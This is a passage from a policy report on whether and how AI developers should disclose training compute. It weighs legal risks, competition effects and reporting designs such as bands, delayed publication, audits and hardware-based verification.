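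The free speech argument might be stronger against a compute law than against a training data law. Judge Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data. A customer choosing a chatbot has less use for a FLOP total, so a state would have to justify the law more by safety or energy use, and a court might then doubt that the figure counts as commercial speech. The state could reduce this risk by collecting the figures and publishing them itself, which the Ninth Circuit treated in the Oregon case as a narrower method than making companies publish their own statements. One of the three judges, dissenting in part, would have applied strict scrutiny to the required reports on costs and profits, and a compute total resembles a cost.

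### Which forms of reporting face a serious obstacle

Reporting compute only to a regulator faces no serious trade secret obstacle in the EU or the US, as long as the regulator has the power to demand the figure and keeps it confidential. Publishing the fact that a released model passed a threshold should be safe in most cases, because competitors already know this about the largest models. A notice about an unreleased model is more sensitive and would need to stay confidential.

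A law requiring developers to publish exact compute totals for future models is probably defensible against a takings claim in the Ninth Circuit, where most large American developers are based. It would be more vulnerable in the First Circuit because of *Philip Morris*. The free speech question remains open in every circuit. In Europe, lawmakers could require publication, but the Commission could not simply release the totals it already holds.

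Publishing compute figures faces the most serious legal obstacles when companies had good reason to think the figures would stay private. A US law that forced developers to publish the compute of closed models trained years ago would invite a takings claim, though the developer would still have to prove that an old figure had value. An agency that collected totals, promised to keep them secret and then published them would be in the weakest position, because the Supreme Court said Monsanto might be owed compensation only for data covered by such a promise.

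## How publishing compute affects competition between developers

Disclosure can hurt a company and still help its customers. Suppose developer A trains a model for $50 million, and developer B needs $100 million to train one that is equally good. If A's compute figure prompts B to look for the saving and B finds it, A loses its lead, but B can afford to charge less or train a better model. Because competition law is meant to protect buyers from weak competition, it is not meant to prevent losses like A's.

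Publishing compute figures could hurt buyers if developers used them to compete less hard, or if a developer never looked for efficiency gains because it expected a rival to copy them. Buyers could benefit if the figures helped new companies enter the market.

### Competition law and shared cost data

Rivals can keep prices high without a formal cartel if each can roughly predict what the others will do. According to the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for competition officials, the rivals need a common understanding of how to behave, a way to detect any company that departs from it, and a credible threat of retaliation. Information about rivals can help with all three.

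EU law starts from the principle that each company must decide independently how to act in the market. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, summarised in the European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), commercially sensitive information includes costs, capacity and production as well as prices. Exchanging it can be illegal even if the companies never agree on a price. In 2019, for example, Portugal's competition authority fined 14 banks for exchanging information about their lending, without alleging that they had also fixed prices.

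Training compute is a large part of a model's cost, so AI developers would take a legal risk if they privately exchanged compute figures. Exchanging plans for future training runs would be riskier, because EU courts have treated exchanges about current and future production capacity as harmful by their nature. A private exchange among only the leading labs could also put smaller developers at a disadvantage, because they would have to compete without information that the leaders had.

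US courts generally judge case by case whether an exchange of information tends to harm competition, unless it is part of a cartel. Companies have less official guidance than they used to. In February 2023 the Department of Justice withdrew a policy under which sharing data at least three months old was unlikely to raise concern. In December 2024 the Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They began a public inquiry into new guidance in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology think tank ITIF, defends the old presumption that a collaboration is legal if the participants together hold no more than 20% of the market. The leading AI developers together would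 probably be too large to qualify.

Publishing a figure differs from exchanging it privately because customers and outsiders see it too. A settlement that the Department of Justice proposed in May 2026 relies partly on this difference. The settlement would require Agri Stats, a company that collects data from competing meat processors, to stop reporting individual companies' production costs and to offer most of its remaining data to anyone in the United States, including buyers.

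Belfield argues, mostly correctly, that sharing sensitive information publicly or with governments should not raise competition law concerns. EU competition law doesn't prohibit exchanges of information that a law requires, and information that everyone can easily get is usually not sensitive. But a company can break competition law with a public statement that signals its plans to rivals, and it remains responsible for anything it chooses to add to a required disclosure. For example, a developer could safely publish a released model's compute if the law required it, but it might break competition law if it added that it would not train anything larger next year unless a rival did.

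### What happens when two firms learn each other's costs

Publishing compute can be legal and still change how hard companies compete. *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly* (Shapiro, 1986) analyzes what happens when a few firms that choose how much to produce learn each other's costs. A two-firm example shows the effect.

Suppose both firms sell the same product, and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units they sell. Each firm's cost per unit is independently either $18 or $42, with equal probability. If costs are secret, each firm's most profitable choice is to make 36 units if its own cost is $18 and 24 if it is $42. If costs are public, each firm also adjusts its output to its rival's cost.

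| Costs per unit | Price, costs secret | Price, costs public | Profits, costs secret | Profits, costs public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both $18 | $48 | $52 | $1,080 each | $1,156 each |
| One $18, one $42 | $60 | $60 | $1,512 and $432 | $1,764 and $324 |
| Both $42 | $72 | $68 | $720 each | $676 each |

The middle row is twice as likely as either of the others. When the firms publish their costs, each one's average profit rises from $936 to $980. Average consumer surplus (what buyers are willing to pay minus what they do pay) falls from $1,836 to $1,816. Buyers lose because they buy the most when both firms have low costs, which is when publication raises the price. The firms gain more than buyers lose, so the total benefit rises. Shapiro found the same pattern for this kind of market in general.

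When the firms' costs differ, publication helps the efficient one, because its rival learns that it faces a lower-cost competitor and produces less. An efficient AI developer would therefore want its costs known. One that objects to publishing presumably either fears imitation, which the example leaves out, or isn't especially efficient.

Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, showed that firms' incentives to share information depend on whether they compete by setting prices or quantities. As Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) describe her result, firms that set prices prefer to hide their costs, because a rival that learned a firm's costs were low would expect low prices and cut its own. Neither model clearly fits AI developers. They publish price lists, which resembles price competition, but they also commit to large amounts of computing capacity in advance, which is more like choosing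 quantities.

The kind of information shared also matters. The OECD note cites Xavier Vives's 1984 work on firms that share information about demand. Better forecasts help each firm match its output to the market, which can prevent shortages but also the occasional gluts that give buyers low prices, so buyers may gain or lose overall.

The example is hard to apply to AI, mainly because $18 and $42 are the costs of making one more unit. A developer has already paid for training before it sells anything, and a compute total gives at best a rough idea of serving costs. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that publishing training compute would raise prices.

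### Concrete prices in Denmark

Publishing actual prices is more dangerous, as the Danish competition authority discovered with ready-mixed concrete. Manufacturers had public list prices but gave most customers secret discounts, typically 25–31%. In October 1993 the authority decided to publish the prices that individual plants actually charged for two grades of concrete, hoping that builders would shop around and push prices down.

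Instead, prices rose by 15–20% within a year, according to *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997). Overall consumer prices rose by only about 2% over the first three quarters of 1994. The effect was largest around Aarhus, Denmark, where the published data covered nearly the whole market. Prices at four plants there jumped by 20–25% between April and July 1994, soon after the first figures came out. Individual plants' prices differed from the average by up to 30% early on, but by only about 2–4% by the end of the data.

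Publication let each company see when a rival had offered a discount, so secret undercutting was no longer profitable. Other explanations for the higher prices fit less well. Construction was recovering, and concrete production rose by almost 20% in 1994, but the plants had plenty of spare capacity and the price of cement, their main raw material, fell. The evidence has a serious gap because the researchers had no prices from before January 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing. The authority evidently lost confidence in the policy and stopped publishing prices in December 1996.

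Publishing the total compute used to train a model would not reveal secret discounts. AI developers already publish their standard prices, and a compute total doesn't show whether a developer has undercut a competitor. A closer parallel to the Danish policy would be a rule requiring developers to publish the discounts they give large business customers.

Developers could in theory use published compute figures to check whether rivals were keeping to an agreement to limit the size of training runs. Such an agreement would save them money but give customers worse models. However, they would learn of a violation only after the model's release, months after the run. Public notices of planned runs would be more useful for enforcing the agreement, because rivals could respond before training finished. There is no sign of such restraint so far. Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure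 in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to its prospectus.

According to the OECD note, the risk of coordination is highest when there are few firms, entry is difficult, products are similar and demand is stable. The market for frontier models has few firms and is hard to enter, which raises the risk, but its products and demand change quickly, which lowers it. The OECD considers disclosure riskier in opaque markets, where it adds the most information, while the European Union's note describes further disclosure as riskier in markets that are already transparent. Neither view is easy to apply to closed AI models, because their prices are fairly transparent and their compute is not.

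### The reward for finding better methods

Forced disclosure may do more damage by discouraging innovation. The best evidence comes from company accounts in Europe. EU law requires limited liability companies to publish full financial statements, which can include profits, research activities and strategy. Countries can let smaller private companies publish much less, with size limits that vary by country.

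Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, used these limits to measure the effect of disclosure. A limit of 50 employees, for instance, requires more companies to report in industries that need many workers than in industries that need few. They calculated what share of each industry would have to report under each country's limits, assuming the same mix of company sizes in every country so that actual differences in size would not distort the comparison. They then compared these shares with confidential innovation surveys from up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018.

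When the law required an extra 10% of an industry's companies to report, the share of companies that introduced new or significantly improved products or processes fell by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 38%. The average company's innovation spending fell by about 16%, but the industry's total spending did not fall, because a few larger companies spent more while smaller ones cut back. The companies that had to report innovated less, while their competitors, suppliers and customers tended to innovate more, apparently because they could learn from the reports.

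Germany provides a second test. Before 2007, only 5–10% of the companies required to publish their accounts did so. After the government began enforcing the requirement, more than 90% did. Innovation fell in the areas and industries with more companies subject to the requirement, and in this case total spending fell as well. Small companies that had a local niche almost to themselves seem to have accounted for much of the decline. Larger competitors may have learned from the published accounts which niches were profitable.

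The European pattern may partly reflect how the rules worked. The largest companies always had to report, so changing the limits mainly exposed smaller companies. The results also don't show whether society was worse off overall, since more innovation isn't always better for buyers.

A compute total reveals much less than a set of accounts. It shows roughly how efficiently a model was trained, but not whether the model makes money or what the developer plans next. Publishing it should therefore affect innovation less than publishing accounts does. The effect should also be smaller than in Pennsylvania's gas industry, where companies had to publish fracking recipes that showed rivals exactly what to copy.

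Developers also keep some of the benefit of a better method when others copy it. Suppose a method costs $10 million to find and halves the compute needed for a training run. A developer whose next run would have cost $100 million saves $50 million. That covers the research even if every rival copies the method immediately, unless competition forces the developer to pass nearly all the saving on to customers. A developer whose run would have cost $10 million saves only $5 million, so it needs to stay ahead of its rivals for a while or sell the method to recover the cost.

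Small, efficient developers of closed models have the most to lose from publishing their training compute, since anyone can already calculate it for most open models.

### Entrants, investors and customers

A company deciding whether to build a frontier model needs to know how much it would cost, but public estimates are often of little help. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler used for 2024, one of the two estimates of GPT-4.5's compute implies a training cost of about $45 million, and the other implies about $2.8 billion. An ambitious startup might raise the first amount, but few could raise the second. The OECD note points out that uncertainty can deter companies from investments they can't reverse, and a training run is one of those.

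An official figure would still cover only part of what an entrant needs to budget for. Final training runs have accounted for only about 10–23% of R&D compute spending at the few developers for which estimates exist, so an entrant that planned only for the final run might need four to ten times as much. It might also need more than the leader if its methods were worse. A very large published figure could even discourage entry, which would give the leaders a reason to count compute as broadly as they could.

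Investors could use the figures to check a company's claims. A startup that says it can match a larger rival with a tenth of the compute is easier to believe if both companies report their totals under the same rules. Major investors in private companies can usually ask for such information, so publication would mostly help shareholders in listed companies and prospective investors. Breuer and colleagues found that publishing accounts made it easier for companies to get financing, but this didn't make up for the harm to innovation.

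Customers have less use for the compute figure. They can test a model and compare prices, and those who care about the energy used in training would learn more from an energy figure.

Competition authorities could use compute to judge which companies are serious rivals. If a leading developer wanted to buy a smaller one, officials would want to know whether the smaller company could have caught up. The MIT study attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, which suggests that a company with far fewer chips would struggle to catch up. Exact totals would let officials test whether this holds for the two companies involved. Officials can usually demand these figures during an investigation, so they don't need them published, but publication would help outsiders check their reasoning.

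### Who bears the cost of reporting

Belfield expects the burden of reporting to be small, because companies already know how much compute they plan to use and the paperwork costs little compared with a frontier training run. The burden is probably small for small developers too if they only have to calculate and publish a total, but it would not be if they also needed an outside audit.

At the same 2024 rental prices, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million, and one of 10²³ FLOP about $70,000. If an audit cost $50,000, it would add less than 0.1% to the cost of the larger run but about 70% to the cost of the smaller one. Breuer (2021), in *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-Wide Resource Allocation*, similarly found that compulsory audits of European companies' accounts only added a fixed cost that deterred smaller entrants, whereas publishing the accounts increased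 competition in product markets. Breuer has since corrected part of the method, so the results warrant some caution.

### A market with few leaders and many smaller developers

The effect on competition depends heavily on which developers have to publish. In the European accounting study, smaller companies became more visible to large ones that had always reported. Under a rule that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller developers could instead learn from the leaders' totals without revealing their own. A rule that started at 10²³ FLOP would also expose small closed developers to companies with far more money to spend on copying them.

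Smaller developers would gain only a little from seeing the leaders' compute totals. The figures would help them plan and raise money, but most would still lack the methods and chips to compete at the frontier. The leaders would also learn from each other's totals and could imitate each other faster. This would tend to benefit customers unless it seriously weakened the incentive to find better methods.

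Publishing compute totals for frontier models after release would therefore probably help competition slightly or make little difference. Developers seem unlikely to use the totals to coordinate on higher prices, because the totals reveal neither discounts nor serving costs. The case for publishing is weaker for planned training runs, because disclosing them could help leading developers coordinate, and for small closed developers, because they have the most to lose from imitation. These conclusions rest on theory and on evidence from other industries, since no country has yet required AI developers to publish their compute totals and measured the effect.

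## Ways to report compute that reveal less about efficiency

A regulator can enforce a threshold without publishing anyone's total, so the last premise of the case against reporting, that no better design would avoid the harm, is wrong for most official purposes. It is closer to right for research on efficiency. Rivals would do the same calculation as researchers, so any public figure precise enough for researchers would also be precise enough for rivals.

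### When a report adds to what rivals know

A report gives rivals new information only if it is more precise than the estimate they already have. Suppose outsiders estimate a model's training compute at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, give or take a factor of three, or between 1 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵. If the developer reports "order of 10²⁵", meaning anything from 1 × 10²⁵ to 10 × 10²⁵, rivals learn almost nothing.

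If the developer reports 3.0 × 10²⁵ instead, only the measurement error remains. With the 30% error that the European Commission allows, the true value lies between 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 3.9 × 10²⁵. The top of this range is less than twice the bottom, compared with nine times before. Dropping the second digit would hide very little, because rounding to 3 × 10²⁵ adds an error of at most 17%.

How much a band reveals depends on its edges as well as its width. If "order of 10²⁵" meant the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, it would cover 3.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Rivals could then rule out everything above 3.2 × 10²⁵, which is about half of their original range on that scale.

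Ordinary bands protect closed models much less well, because outsiders can only guess at those models' compute. These are the models whose developers object to reporting. If an estimate of compute could be off by a factor of 31, a band one order of magnitude wide would improve a rival's estimate of efficiency from within a factor of about 60 to within about 13. An exact figure would narrow it only slightly further, to about 10. To leave rivals unsure by a factor of 30, a band would have to cover a roughly 150-fold range, such as 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁷.

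### Threshold notices

A threshold notice is a band with only a lower limit. For the model in the example, "above 10²⁵" adds nothing to the outside estimate. A notice reveals more when the threshold falls inside the range outsiders consider possible. For instance, if OpenAI announced that GPT-4.5's training compute exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, that would rule out the lower of the two published estimates.

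The dates of announcements can also reveal roughly how many chips a developer used. Suppose a developer announced that a run had passed 10²⁵ FLOP and, 30 days later, that it had passed 10²⁶. The run would have performed 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, which takes about 88,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation. Publishing both notices together after the model's release would avoid this.

A regulator that receives only yes-or-no answers will struggle to keep the threshold up to date. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising the threshold as training runs grow. To raise it, officials need to know which models would still be above the new level. They also need a careful estimate from any developer close to the current threshold. A developer whose best estimate is 5 × 10²⁵ does not need to be more precise, because it is above a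 10²⁵ threshold even if the estimate is off by a factor of two.

### Reporting only to a regulator

Reporting compute only to a regulator reveals nothing to rivals unless the figure gets out, and it gives officials an exact total that they can use for almost any purpose. Officials can also check the total. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the developer's hardware-based and architecture-based estimates with a third based on energy use, and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that something is wrong. However, estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, and a company could falsify all its numbers so that they agree.

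Cloud providers' records are harder for a developer to falsify. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report the FLOP each customer used, twice a year, to the US export control agency or to accredited auditors. A half-year total would combine training, experiments and serving users, so it would give officials an upper limit on the compute used in any one run without showing how efficient the run was. The check is weaker when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, as with Google. European officials face a further problem because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

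The main drawback of giving the inputs only to officials is that outsiders can't check the compute figure. Anyone can question the MIT study's figure for DeepSeek-V3 because DeepSeek published the number of active parameters. A similar mistake could go unnoticed if only officials had that number.

Confidential data held by regulators sometimes leaks. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had accessed documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid vaccine, some of which later appeared online. A leaked compute total would do roughly the same harm as a published one, so the expected harm is the harm of publication times the chance of a leak while the figure is still sensitive. Suppose publication would cost a developer $10 million, the figure stays sensitive for two years, and the chance of a leak is 2% a year. The expected cost is about $400,000. The real probability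 is unknown, and a valuable enough file would attract more attackers.

The other information officials store with the compute total, such as the descriptions of training methods in the EU form, probably matters more than the total. Officials could reduce the damage from a leak by keeping the compute figure in a separate system and by reading the more sensitive documents at the developer's offices without taking copies. Notices of planned training runs need the most protection.

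### Publishing after a delay

A regulator could also publish exact totals late, once they had lost most of their value to rivals. How long that takes depends on the developer's lead and on how fast everyone else improves:

time for the field to catch up, in years = log(lead) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

The table uses the two rates discussed earlier, 2.5-fold and tenfold a year.

| Developer's lead at release | Field improves 2.5-fold a year | Field improves tenfold a year |
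|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 14 months | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 30 months | 12 months |
| 30-fold | 45 months | 18 months |

After a one-year delay, a tenfold lead would disappear at the faster rate and shrink to fourfold at the slower one. After two years at the slower rate, it would be 1.6-fold, which is too small for a rival to detect from a compute total, but a thirtyfold lead would by then still be nearly fivefold. So a two-year delay would protect all but the most exceptional developers, and one year would be enough if the faster rate is right.

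Once the field has caught up, an old compute figure would give rivals little reason to suspect that they had missed a method, because the total would no longer look unusual. The figure could still have some value, since rivals who reached the same efficiency with different methods might gain by adding the one they had missed.

Delayed reporting gives the public an outdated picture. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest run in a public database with a two-year delay would be about a sixteenth the size of the largest current run. Such data would be acceptable for studying long-term trends but wouldn't help anyone prepare for the next model.

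### Totals for several developers together

A regulator could add up the developers' figures and publish only the sum. If there are only two developers, each can subtract its own figure from the sum to find the other's. If there are three, any two can find the third's by sharing their figures.

A bigger problem is that the largest run can make up most of the total. Suppose four developers used 8, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the regulator published the sum, 10²⁷. If outsiders believed that the three smaller runs together used between 1 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶, they could estimate the largest at between 7 × 10²⁶ and 9 × 10²⁶. That range is narrower than the measurement error the Commission allows. Statistical offices often withhold totals that one or two firms dominate, but in such a concentrated industry that could mean withholding most totals.

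Publishing the number of models in each compute range would be safer than publishing their total compute. A statement that five models fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would help lawmakers decide where to put a threshold, and a rival couldn't subtract its own compute from it to get another developer's exact figure. Neither counts nor totals would let anyone compare developers, and a regulator would still have to collect the individual figures first.

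### Inspection by an auditor

An auditor can examine a developer's records and publish only a conclusion, such as "below 10²⁶ FLOP". The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose would suit such an audit well, because it gives a reason for each estimate and exemption. They would accept reasonable estimates where exact counts don't exist. For example, a developer that bought synthetic data from another company's model could estimate the compute from the price. They also recommend a separate threshold for cost, partly because an auditor can check an invoice even when nobody knows how many operations it covers.

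An auditor can sometimes establish an upper limit on training compute without seeing details of the training. In 90 days, 6,000 H100 chips can perform at most about 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations, even at their peak speed for 8-bit numbers. An auditor who confirmed that a model was trained from scratch on those chips alone, in that time, could certify that its training compute was below 10²⁶ operations without knowing the model's size, its data or the chips' utilisation. This doesn't work for a run on a much larger cluster, because the theoretical maximum would be above the threshold even if the actual total was not.

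Checking the actual total can require much more access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which a data centre that both sides trust repeats parts of the training. The data centre needs the full record of the run, including the architecture, settings and data, so a developer trying to protect its efficiency information would have to disclose its methods to the data centre. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting an inspector read records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. That would protect large files, but an inspector could still remember the kind of secret that Dario Amodei compared to a one-line equation.

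Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, though it takes a lot of work and can't provide continuous monitoring. An ordinary audit is probably enough for a developer that is broadly honest but wants to keep its total compute secret from rivals.

### Charts that hide the units

OpenAI's GPT-4 report shows how a company can publish something about compute without giving an amount. OpenAI fitted this curve to its smaller models:

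L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss, C is training compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Dividing every value of C by GPT-4's compute, as OpenAI did in the chart, changes a but not b or c, so readers can still see the slope. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1 and a model trained with a ten-thousandth of its compute is at 0.0001.

The protection depends on keeping the absolute compute of every model on the chart secret. If OpenAI had revealed that the model at 0.0001 of GPT-4's compute took 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, anyone could have multiplied by 10,000 and found that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

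OpenAI also measured the loss on its own internal code, so rivals couldn't test their models on the same data. A second chart used HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, which makes comparison easier, although the chart covered only some of the problems.

These charts are useful evidence of how well a developer can predict what its next model will do. OpenAI recorded its HumanEval predictions for GPT-4 before training finished, and they were mostly accurate, but the model did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems that OpenAI tested. A regulator might reasonably want to see them, but the charts are no use for enforcing a threshold, estimating energy use or comparing companies.

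### Proving a limit without revealing the training

An auditor has to see a developer's confidential information to check it. Researchers hope to avoid this with cryptography and specialised hardware. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets a developer prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. However, it is much harder to prove that a hidden number is the compute the developer actually used than to prove that the number is below 10²⁶.

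*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) outlined an early design that could verify total compute, among other things, while keeping the model and data confidential. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's parameters during training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and securely repeat parts of the training to check that the saved copies matched the record. Shavit acknowledged unsolved problems, including that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features.

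Petrie and colleagues propose building the counting into the hardware. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that recorded its work and issued signed receipts. If three groups of chips contributed 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model, the processors would add these up to 9 × 10²⁵ but disclose only that the total was less than 10²⁶. A company could also show that it had not secretly trained a larger model by producing receipts that accounted for all the capacity of its data centres. One open problem is how to stop a developer from hiding compute, for instance by presenting the results of earlier computation as ordinary training data.

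Ansari lists this kind of metering among the mechanisms that still need research, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread. H100 chips already have counters for their operations, but Nvidia designed these for debugging, so they offer little protection against an owner who wants to cheat.

Cryptographic proofs of training are extremely slow to generate. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The paper's own method is much faster because it skips the training and proves how well the finished model performs on text chosen by an auditor. In tests of the method's main components, generating a proof took 41–59 seconds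 for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But because it doesn't cover the training steps, the method can't show that a model's training compute was below a threshold.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records training by saving a short fingerprint of the model at every update, then repeats randomly chosen updates to catch false records. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to about 2 billion parameters, and training the largest took up to 19% longer. The software is meant to show which data a developer used, but a verifier who also knew the compute needed for each update could presumably multiply it by the number of updates to get the training run's compute. That figure wouldn't include compute used for a teacher model or synthetic data.

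Other researchers look for physical signs of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used a sensor on a chip's power supply to distinguish training from other work, and detected nearly all the training that the researchers had tried to disguise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a similar method for a whole data centre, but only in simulation. Both methods can detect undeclared training without access to the model, but neither counts operations.

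*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording a hash, or digital fingerprint, of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. An inspector would hold only the hashes and could later ask for randomly chosen records to be checked in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Nobody has built the recording device yet.

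None of this work has proved a compute total for a frontier training run. The experiments with small models and single chips are encouraging, but for now a developer that wants to prove its training compute was below 10²⁶ operations without publishing more will need an auditor or regulator that both sides trust.

### Which purposes need an exact public figure

A regulator can enforce a threshold without publishing compute figures. It needs a good estimate from developers near the threshold, and the public needs to know at most which models are above it.

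For energy accounting, energy figures are more useful than compute figures. Utilisation varies so much that even an exact FLOP total leaves a roughly threefold range for energy use, before accounting for differences between chips. A developer could report energy directly, but an exact figure for each model would let rivals narrow down its compute. A combined figure for each region or company would be enough for planning electricity supply.

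To prepare for new models, the public needs an early compute figure, but it can be rough. Belfield wants schools, job centres and outside evaluators to have some warning of what is coming, and a wide band would be enough to show whether the next model was about the same size as the last or ten times larger. The split he suggests for security, in which companies publish a general statement and give governments the details, would also work for compute.

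Researchers studying broad trends can also use bands, because models already vary so much in efficiency. By a rough calculation, they would need about a fifth more models to get equally precise results from bands one order of magnitude wide as from exact totals. That loss of precision is modest for a study of hundreds of models but serious for a study of frontier models, because there are only a few of them.

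Research on a particular developer's efficiency is the hardest case, because its findings are what the developer wants to hide. Delaying publication would help, as would giving approved researchers confidential access, which is how economists studied innovation surveys in Europe. Even for this research, one significant figure would be enough because the other errors are much larger, and none of these purposes requires a public total to two significant figures.

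| Design | What rivals learn | What it supports | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public threshold notice | Little, unless the threshold falls within their range of estimates | Showing which models the rules cover | Updating the threshold; measuring efficiency |
| Public band, one order of magnitude wide | Little about well-estimated models; almost as much as an exact figure about others | Early warning; research on broad trends | Decisions about models near a threshold |
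| Exact figure for the regulator only | Nothing, unless it leaks | Enforcement; updating the threshold | Outside research and scrutiny |
| Exact figure published after two years | How efficient the developer used to be | Research on past models | Early warning |
| Combined total | Sometimes the largest developer's figure | Industry-wide energy estimates | Comparing developers |
| Auditor's conclusion | Only the conclusion, if the auditor keeps the rest secret | Confirming that a model is above or below a threshold | Outside research |
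| Chart with GPT-4 set to 1 | How quickly performance improves with compute | Judging a developer's forecasts | Enforcement; energy estimates; comparing developers |
| Cryptographic or hardware proof | Only the claim proved | Confirming a limit without trusting an auditor, if it can work at scale | Frontier training runs, for now |
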